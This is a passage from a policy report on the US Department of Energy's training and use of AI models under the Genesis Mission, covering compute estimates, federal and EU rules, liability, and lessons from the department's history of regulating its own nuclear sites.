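The Genesis Mission then created a broader programme. In December 2025 the department awarded Argonne $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Rick Stevens, who leads AuroraGPT, also directs ModCon.

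ModCon mostly supports specialised science. ModCon's presentation (2026) lists teams working on subjects including fusion, combustion, nuclear plants, the power grid and biology. ModCon's central staff give these teams shared tools for preparing data, evaluating models and coordinating AI agents. They are also building PRISM, a model meant to reason about several kinds of scientific data, but the presentation does not give its size. ModCon released its first resources, instructions and workflows for AI coding tools, in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026).

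### Genesis-Science-1

The department's most ambitious public language model is Genesis-Science-1, which it announced in July 2026 with Arcee AI, an American company that trains open models. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company does most of the development work. It secures the computing, trains the model and releases it, while laboratory scientists provide data, define realistic research tasks and check the results.

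Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" model, with open weights due by the end of 2026, but gives no figure for training compute. Arcee's previous large model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token. If Genesis-Science-1 kept the same ratio, it would use about 32 billion per token, and training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With 85 billion active parameters, training on the same data would take just over 10^25 FLOP. The design with fewer active parameters seems more likely, so the model will probably stay below the threshold. However, Arcee is building it on its next generation of Trinity models, and the compute used to train any inherited weights also counts.

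Arcee would be the developer under definitions based on who trains the model. Who counts as the EU provider would depend on whose name the model is released under, which is uncertain because the Department of Energy (2026) presented Genesis-Science-1 as its own first open-weight model for research.

### Fine-tuning and running company models

Laboratories can also start with a finished model and adapt it. Reflection AI, another American company, has agreed to supply models that the laboratories can customise with their own data. In return, Reflection will use the department's computing as Genesis projects deploy its models, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). When the partnership began in May 2026, Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model.

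Running a model adds nothing to its training compute, however much machine time it takes. In one test on 2,048 Aurora nodes, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes, according to ModCon. By September 2025, Argonne's own service offered about 30 models, and Thakur lists only four from AuroraGPT. Most of the others came from companies such as Meta, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

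The laboratories also use closed models. In 2025 Los Alamos installed an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. In *Advancing the next era of national science*, OpenAI promises further support under the Genesis Mission.

| Activity | Example | Published scale | Likely developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | AuroraGPT-7B-2T | About 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, calculated from its size | Argonne's contractor |
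| Company training with laboratory data | Genesis-Science-1 | About a trillion parameters; compute unpublished | Arcee, though the department could be the EU provider |
| Fine-tuning | Customised Reflection AI models | Unpublished | Reflection, unless the laboratory makes a large enough change |
| Running a finished model | Llama 3.3 70B on Aurora | No new training | Meta |

### Science models outside the general-purpose rules

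A specialised model can use a great deal of compute without being general-purpose. A model trained only to predict how plasma behaves inside a fusion reactor, like one that only plays chess, would fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models even if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws would not cover it either.

A scientific purpose alone does not exempt a model from these rules. AuroraGPT and Genesis-Science-1 produce text and code, and people could use a large version of either for much more than science.

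The gap matters most in biology, where a narrow model may still be dangerous. One ModCon team is building foundation models of biological systems. The general-purpose rules might not cover a model that designs harmful proteins, because it can't hold a conversation. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold for biological models, and no federal rule has replaced it.

### The case for a laboratory-built model

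Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of the Genesis Mission, is the most prominent supporter of frontier models for science. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he named them among the mission's most important goals. He told Congress in December 2025 that well-prepared data would take AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering, according to Zhang. The laboratories have decades of experimental results, simulation logs and specialised software, much of which companies can't get elsewhere.

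Gil's argument supports training models on laboratory data more than having a laboratory train them. For Genesis-Science-1, the department is giving the data to a company after a release review.

Secret data gives the laboratories a better reason to train their own frontier-scale models. Many laboratory employees have security clearances, and the weapons laboratories have classified machines. These laboratories could train a model on nuclear weapons data that could never go into an ordinary commercial data centre. According to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration is concentrating on classified AI development. Even then, it would usually be cheaper to further train a company's model on the secret data, because a general model learns most of its language and reasoning from public text.

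The laboratories also have long experience with explosives, pathogens and nuclear material, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. This experience would help a laboratory evaluate a dangerous model, but it would be less useful for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

Misha Laskin, Reflection AI's chief executive, argues that scientists need to take a model apart to understand and customise it. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives practical reasons for similar access. A laboratory may need to keep one version for years or run it entirely on its own computers. Open weights would meet those needs regardless of who trained the model.

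### Money, staff and dependence on companies

Funding is the most immediate obstacle. In November 2026 Gil said, "We are limited by funding", according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for all of the department's Genesis work, less than the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. A laboratory that already owns a machine would avoid rental costs, but it would still need electricity, staff and many months of computing time.

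Other research competes for the same money and machines. Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Training a large language model on Aurora would also take computing time from other sciences. Solstice would ease the shortage, but even the whole machine, with Blackwell chips, would need almost ten months to perform the 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP that Epoch AI's long-run trend implies for a leading model of mid-2026.

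Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of the House Science Committee, supports the mission but told Gil that budget cuts would damage it. She said the administration had "fired world-class scientists" and ended billions of dollars in grants. The department counts about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff across all fields, but it is short of people who have trained very large models. Leading AI companies can offer them shares and much higher pay than a contractor can, because the department limits the salaries it reimburses.

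Partnerships also reduce the laboratories' need to build their own models. Companies have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. Power Magazine describes a division of labour in which laboratories provide data, expertise and rare facilities, while industry provides frontier models and scale. This suits most scientists, because they can use a better model immediately and the laboratory doesn't have to spend several years trying to catch up.

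A national laboratory could still plausibly train a model just above 10^25 FLOP, since Aurora could do so in about a month using a quarter of its chips at about 30–40% utilisation. Catching up with the largest companies would require a much bigger political decision. The government could also train a classified model, so the weapons laboratories may have done more than the public record shows.

### Rules for development and rules for use

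No federal rule requires reporting based on training compute. The rules that do apply to a laboratory cover only parts of its AI work, often for reasons that predate modern AI.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the main rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it and provide human oversight. The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop themselves, but these safeguards depend on how the AI is used, so training a 10^26 FLOP model for research would not trigger them by itself. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

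OMB's memorandum M-25-22, which covers purchases of AI, directs agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. These memoranda bind agencies, so a laboratory's contractor must follow them only as far as the Department of Energy passes them on.

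The department has published a guide to using generative AI and a playbook for managing AI risks, which also covers development, but only as guidance. ModCon's safety team is building tools that attack a model to find weaknesses and help researchers fix them. Gil said in early 2026 that teams were including such exercises from the start, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. These practices are useful, but none requires a laboratory to test a large model for dangerous abilities before release. The announcements for Genesis-Science-1 require human approval for safety and publication decisions but mention no specific tests for biological or cyber risks.

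Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is generally classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. A model trained on open papers could therefore produce classified information by working out details of a weapon. A laboratory that trained a model on classified data would almost certainly have to treat the weights as classified too, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* criticises the Genesis order for lacking public rules on how to classify such models and vet outside suppliers.

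Export controls can affect international teams at the laboratories, because showing sensitive technology to a foreign scientist inside the United States can count as an export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, excluding openly published weights. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

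| Rule | Does it affect development? | Does it affect use or release? |
|---|---|---|
| Directives in the laboratory's contract | Yes, for example through cybersecurity and access rules | Yes |
| M-25-21 | Little, since the main safeguards depend on use | Yes, for high-impact AI |
| M-25-22 and M-26-04 | Only indirectly, through what the agency buys | Yes, for AI the agency buys |
| Classification law | Yes, for training data, staff and machines | Yes, for weights and outputs |
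| Export controls | Yes, if foreign staff or partners see controlled technology | Yes, for transfers abroad |

### Who pays if a laboratory model causes harm?

A victim would probably sue the contractor. Federal law allows some negligence claims against the government over the acts of its employees, but generally not over those of its contractors.

The department would often end up paying for damages, because its standard contracts generally reimburse the contractor for those that insurance does not cover. The exceptions are serious failings by managers, such as wilful misconduct or bad faith. This arrangement makes it easier for a non-profit or university to run a hazardous site, but it also weakens the contractor's financial incentive to be careful with a model. The risk of losing its fee or contract only partly offsets this.

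The Price-Anderson Act also protects contractors against claims from nuclear accidents. It would not cover a cyberattack carried out with a laboratory's model unless the attack caused a nuclear incident. Public Law 85-804 lets the government promise contractors broader protection for unusually hazardous defence work. The department could consider this for a classified model, but the protection isn't automatic.

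In a standard cooperative research agreement, the company covers claims over products it makes from the joint work, except where the government or the contractor was negligent. The department and Arcee do not appear to have published the terms of their agreement for Genesis-Science-1. Those terms matter because anyone can modify an open model after release, and a court may find it hard to separate Arcee's mistakes from those of the scientists who supplied data and tests.

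### When would the EU's rules apply?

A laboratory can train and use a model in the United States without becoming a provider under the EU AI Act. That could change if somebody supplies the weights on the EU market and the supply counts as commercial. The Department of Energy (2026) wants both companies and researchers to build on its open models, so it would struggle to present Genesis-Science-1 as a purely academic release.

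Access through a programming interface could also count, but Argonne's service was open only to laboratory staff and users of the computing centre when Thakur described it in 2025.

The Act excludes foreign public authorities only in a narrow case involving law enforcement and judicial cooperation. However, the Commission would face legal and political obstacles in fining the US government, so a contractor or company would be an easier target.

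An American provider that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and released it in the EU would have the usual notification and safety duties, and would need a representative there. EU duties would not apply to a classified model that never left American government systems.

Scientific partnerships are less clear. Argonne belongs to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, a network of more than 80 organisations that includes Jülich and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Sending weights to Jülich for a joint experiment would fall into the same grey area as sharing them between two universities. The transfer would look much more commercial if Jülich then offered the model to companies.

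## Can a government regulate its own frontier AI development?

A government can write safety rules for its own AI work, but the American nuclear record suggests it will enforce them weakly unless someone outside the responsible agency can inspect and stop the work. In 1974 Congress separated the regulation of commercial nuclear power from its promotion, but left most of the government's own nuclear sites to be regulated by the agency that ran them, now the Department of Energy. The department could end up regulating its own AI work too. The European Commission has a milder conflict of interest, because it funds public AI projects and enforces the law on them but does not train the models.

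### One agency with incompatible jobs

From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme as a government monopoly. A 1954 law opened the technology to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, encouraging a civilian industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The AEC put weapons and promotion first, which gradually damaged public confidence in its safety work.

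The leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worried about losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and about stifling a young industry with unnecessary rules. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. As Walker recounts, the AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. By then Congress had required the panel to review every power reactor application and had made its reports public.

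That did not remove the underlying problem. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that broke up the AEC, cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and developing technology for it. President Ford signed the law that October. According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a new energy research agency opened in January 1975, and the research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

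The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However, the act gave the NRC authority over only a few of the energy agency's own facilities, chiefly demonstration power reactors and long-term stores of highly radioactive waste. The energy agency remained responsible for safety at its weapons plants and most of its research sites.

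### How the Department of Energy regulated itself

The department and its predecessors left widespread contamination at their sites. Safety, health and environmental concerns had often come second to weapons production, according to LegiStorm's *Safety and Health Oversight at DOE Defense Nuclear Facilities* (1994), which summarises testimony from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

In 1988 Congress created an outside body to review safety at the weapons sites. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1996) described its role as giving advice and recommendations to the president and the secretary of energy. The secretary must answer each recommendation publicly but may reject it. Pressure from the board still helped persuade the Department of Energy to plan to remove spent fuel from ageing storage basins at the Hanford site in Washington State.

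In the same year, Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act so that the department could fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety requirements. The department first had to reissue those requirements as enforceable rules. According to a digest of GAO reports by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign organisation, the department had done so in only two of 11 safety areas about a decade later. Some contractors, including the University of California, were exempt from paying fines. Congress ended that exemption for new contracts in 2005.

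An advisory committee appointed by the energy secretary examined the whole system in 1995 and concluded that the contamination and the cleanup cost were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". It also concluded that the department had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny. Grumbly (1996), the department's acting under secretary, reported that the committee wanted existing outside agencies to regulate essentially all aspects of safety at the nuclear sites.

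One member refused to endorse the report as a whole. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno*, DiNunno (1995) pointed out that most of the contamination dated from before 1980 and that environmental laws passed since then already restricted the department. He agreed that the department had no reason in principle to keep regulating itself outside the weapons programme. But the committee had not compared costs with benefits, and he saw no proof that outside regulators would make the sites much safer than a well-run internal programme under the board's oversight.

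### The NRC's trial inspections

The department at first accepted the committee's advice and endorsed a ten-year plan to phase out self-regulation. A new secretary, Federico Peña, chose a trial instead. In 1998 the NRC began simulating regulation at parts of Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates ordinary workplaces, took part at Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

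The NRC found that it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge facilities immediately. Savannah River needed some changes but had no safety problems that required prompt action. OSHA was more critical, counting 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious. It calculated that it would have fined Oak Ridge $75,000 and Berkeley $58,000.

The main dispute was over money. Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, testified for GAO that the department's estimates appeared inflated:

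| Cost at the trial sites | Department's estimate | Reply from the NRC or GAO |
|---|---|---|
| One-time transition at all three sites | $7–23 million | Few changes needed; the NRC's own transition would cost about $2 million |
| Dismantling two old accelerators at Berkeley | Up to $75 million more | The laboratory planned to dismantle them anyway, at about half that cost |
| Radiation alarms at Oak Ridge | About $4 million, within the transition estimate | The NRC would probably waive the requirement |
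| Yearly inspections at all three sites | $2–4 million | The NRC's own inspections would cost less than $1 million |

The trials covered no weapons sites, and they did not show that the department's civilian laboratories were unsafe. Dicus (1999), testifying as the NRC's chairman in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, said that the department's requirements, "when adhered to", generally gave protection comparable to the NRC's. The stronger argument for outside regulation was that an independent body would make sure the department followed its own rules. Dicus also expected outside regulation to remove a conflict of interest and make the process more open to the public.

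### Why outside regulation never came

In February 1999 the next secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the idea. He argued that the trials had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits and that the money would do more good elsewhere. He also disagreed with the NRC about how flexible its rules would be at unusual facilities.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) told Congress that outside regulation of the Department of Energy's weapons sites would harm national security, raise costs and do little for the department's credibility. The board knew the sites well, but it also had an interest in the outcome, since a full regulator might have taken over its work.

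Congress tried again in 2001, directing the Department of Energy to prepare a plan for outside regulation of its ten science laboratories. The department responded by proposing more studies. The contractors GAO interviewed, who did most of the department's scientific work, all supported outside regulation, provided the department cut back its own inspections. Some expected to reduce their safety and environmental staff by up to 30%, according to GAO's *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* (Jones, 2002).

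Other countries had already made the change. GAO found that Belgium, France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did not let government agencies regulate their own nuclear safety at civilian research sites. France and the United Kingdom also used outside regulators for parts of their nuclear weapons research.

GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) records that a congressional committee called the Department of Energy's plan "grossly inadequate". But Congress did not pass a law to impose outside regulation, and the department concluded that the costs would exceed the benefits. Ten years of inquiries had mostly favoured outside regulation, but the department, which stood to lose control, could keep asking for more evidence.

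### The department begins approving private reactors

Since 2025 the government has moved in the opposite direction. In May of that year President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme for private test reactors outside its laboratories, aiming to start a nuclear chain reaction in at least three of them by 4 July 2026. In August the department selected 11 projects from ten companies. The companies can use the department's authorisation for their test reactors instead of an NRC licence, but they will generally still need a licence to sell electricity commercially.

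In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety rules for these reactors and shared the new rules with the companies before making them public. The department argued that it was removing unnecessary requirements without weakening safety. Whatever the merits of individual changes, it was now promoting private reactors, approving them and writing their safety rules, all with a presidential deadline to meet. Congress had ended a similar combination of roles in 1974.

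The legal boundary is also debatable. Under the 1974 act, the NRC licenses department reactors that demonstrate a design's suitability for commercial use. The department's authority over the new projects therefore depends partly on treating them as research, even though their developers hope to sell the designs. An AI laboratory could make the same argument about a large model that it trained for research but intended to release.

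### How the conflict would arise in AI

If a Department of Energy laboratory trained a frontier-scale model, department officials could be responsible for funding the training run, judging the test results and deciding whether to release the model. A bad result could embarrass the same officials who had promised the model to Congress.

Proposals to regulate private AI companies would add another conflict. The lapsed 2024 bill behind the FASST proposal would have tasked the Department of Energy with both developing advanced models and evaluating AI risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024).

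The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, goes further. It would require the department to set up a mandatory testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy a system commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. Those who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

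The department's expertise makes it a reasonable choice for testing models, but it would be poorly suited to licensing them. It might have to rule on an application from a partner such as Nvidia or Arcee AI while depending on that company for computing or a flagship model, and the same officials would handle applications from rivals without such a partnership. Under the bill, the department would also give Congress options for managing superintelligent AI, including nationalisation, so it would be advising on whether the government should take over companies it regulates.

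The bill concerns systems in interstate or foreign commerce, so it is unclear whether it would cover a model that a national laboratory built for its own use. The question may not arise soon, because LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee in September 2025, and the bill will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes first.

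The federal government already has a testing body outside the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI evaluates companies' models, mostly under voluntary agreements, and develops testing methods. Energy Department laboratories have worked with it on national security risks. CAISI could give a second opinion on a laboratory's model, but it has no power to license models or order changes. It is also not completely independent, because the Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI.

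### The European Commission as funder and enforcer

In the EU, the European Commission helps pay for EuroHPC JU's supercomputers and represents the EU on the JU's governing board, where it generally holds half the votes. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. The AI Office is part of the Commission department that leads EU supercomputing policy, and its tasks include encouraging AI innovation.

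EUROPA is the most likely test, because the Commission selected the consortium to build a model meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign companies. If the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the consortium contests the model's classification, the Commission will have to decide whether to accept the consortium's argument. Doing so could save a favoured project money and delay, but the Commission might look impartial if it rejected even a good argument.

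This conflict is closer to the AEC's promotion of private reactors than to the Energy Department's control of its own sites. The European Commission does not employ EUROPA's researchers or run the computers, and a company could challenge its decisions in court. But the consortium could lose EU funding or a future contract if relations worsened, which gives the Commission influence beyond its legal powers.

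A model released by EuroHPC JU itself would be a harder case. Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, supervises the AI systems of EU institutions. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it would be enforcing them against a body that it partly funds and helps govern.

### Comparing the remedies

Several kinds of outside check could reduce these conflicts, but few can stop a dangerous project:

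| Remedy | Existing example | Could it stop a run or release? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator | NRC | Yes, with suitable powers | Needs a new law, money and specialist staff |
| Outside advisory board | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | No | The agency can reject its advice |
| Inspectors general and auditors | GAO, European Court of Auditors | No | They often arrive after the important decisions |
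| Parliamentary oversight | US Congress, European Parliament | Yes, by changing the law or, in some cases, the budget | It is slow, and members may favour the project |
| Embedded outside evaluators | NRC inspectors based at power plants | Only if the law or contract allows it | They depend on the developer for access |

A separate regulator is the strongest remedy if it has enough staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was willing to supervise the Energy Department only if it received extra money, because it did not want to neglect commercial plants. Its staffing was then at a 20-year low. A regulator's legal independence can also fail to protect it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of the grounds for removal in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974.

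A new AI regulator could use the laboratories' expertise instead of duplicating it. The 1974 act requires the energy agency to provide the NRC with research services, at the NRC's expense, along with information and access to its facilities. An AI law could make the same arrangement for computing time and specialist tests. If a national laboratory developed the model, though, the regulator should use testers who do not work for that laboratory's contractor.

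An advisory board would be quicker to create, and its members could hold security clearances. The breeder reactor case shows the risk of relying on advice alone, since the AEC heard its experts' doubts and issued the permit anyway. Publishing the advice makes it harder to ignore, but publication is least feasible for secret projects.

GAO criticised the Energy Department's self-regulation for years, but its criticism did not end the practice. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, have easier access to internal records than GAO does, but presidents can dismiss them, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. Auditors are most useful for checking whether a laboratory did the safety work it reported.

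Legislators have more power than auditors but are not always more cautious. In the 1950s, the Democratic majority on Congress's atomic energy committee wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to develop nuclear power faster, and two committee members proposed requiring the commission to build six pilot plants. Congress could still attach conditions to the department's AI budget, such as requiring an outside evaluation before the department releases any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That would have more effect than asking the department for another plan.

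Embedded evaluators would work at the laboratory during a training run. They could test intermediate versions of the model and compare the laboratory's compute estimate with the machine's usage records. They would need the right to report problems outside the department, because the laboratory could otherwise restrict their access or keep their findings private.

An independent board and outside testing would probably be enough for a laboratory model just above 10^25 FLOP and well behind the best open models. A laboratory that tried to match the leading companies would need a regulator able to block deployment. In the EU, the Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. It could promise to do so for every systemic-risk model trained with substantial EU support, and to publish their conclusions as far as security allows. Moving enforcement to a separate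 agency would be cleaner but slower, because it would require new legislation, and EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Secrecy makes regulation harder in both fields. A regulator can employ inspectors with security clearances, as the British and French examples suggest, but it first has to know that a project exists. A nuclear plant is harder to hide than a training run because it is a large fixed building with radioactive material inside. A laboratory could train a classified model on a machine that also runs routine weapons simulations, then copy the weights to another secure site. Inspectors would need the right to see usage records for the whole machine, including those for projects the laboratory had not declared.

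Stolen model weights can also spread harm more widely than contamination, which often stays near a site for decades, where neighbours and inspectors can measure it. Copies of the weights may appear anywhere, and cleaning up the laboratory will not remove them.

Decisions in AI leave much less time for review. The dispute over outside regulation of the department's laboratories lasted about ten years, while Solstice, with Blackwell chips, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. A regulator could approve a laboratory's security and testing procedures in advance and then concentrate on each model's results, since it could not study every run from the beginning. The NRC similarly thought that regulating a whole nuclear site would be more efficient than licensing one building at a time, because the buildings shared emergency services, radiation protection and other safety systems.

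Early nuclear licensing required a permit to build a plant and then a licence to operate it. An AI regulator could likewise review a project before training and again before release. The Atomic Energy Commission often let construction begin while safety questions remained open, expecting to settle them later. That approach saves time but makes it harder to refuse the operating licence, because the plant is nearly finished by then. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to approve a model if a laboratory had already spent months of scarce computing time on it.

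A larger difference is that AI has no agreed safety standard. By 1998 the NRC and OSHA had detailed rules on matters such as radiation doses and workplace hazards, so OSHA could count 75 violations at Oak Ridge. AI evaluators can measure whether a model helps people break into computers, but they have not agreed how much help would make releasing it unacceptable. In that respect, AI regulation is closer to nuclear licensing in 1956, when the chairman of the AEC's expert panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

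That uncertainty makes independence more important, because officials with a stake in a project have more room to interpret unclear results in its favour. It also limits what an outside regulator could fairly enforce at first. The regulator could begin with duties that are easier to check: notifying it before training, protecting the weights, running specified tests and reporting serious incidents. The department should make these duties binding on its contractors, since its history of nuclear fines shows how little it can enforce through guidance.
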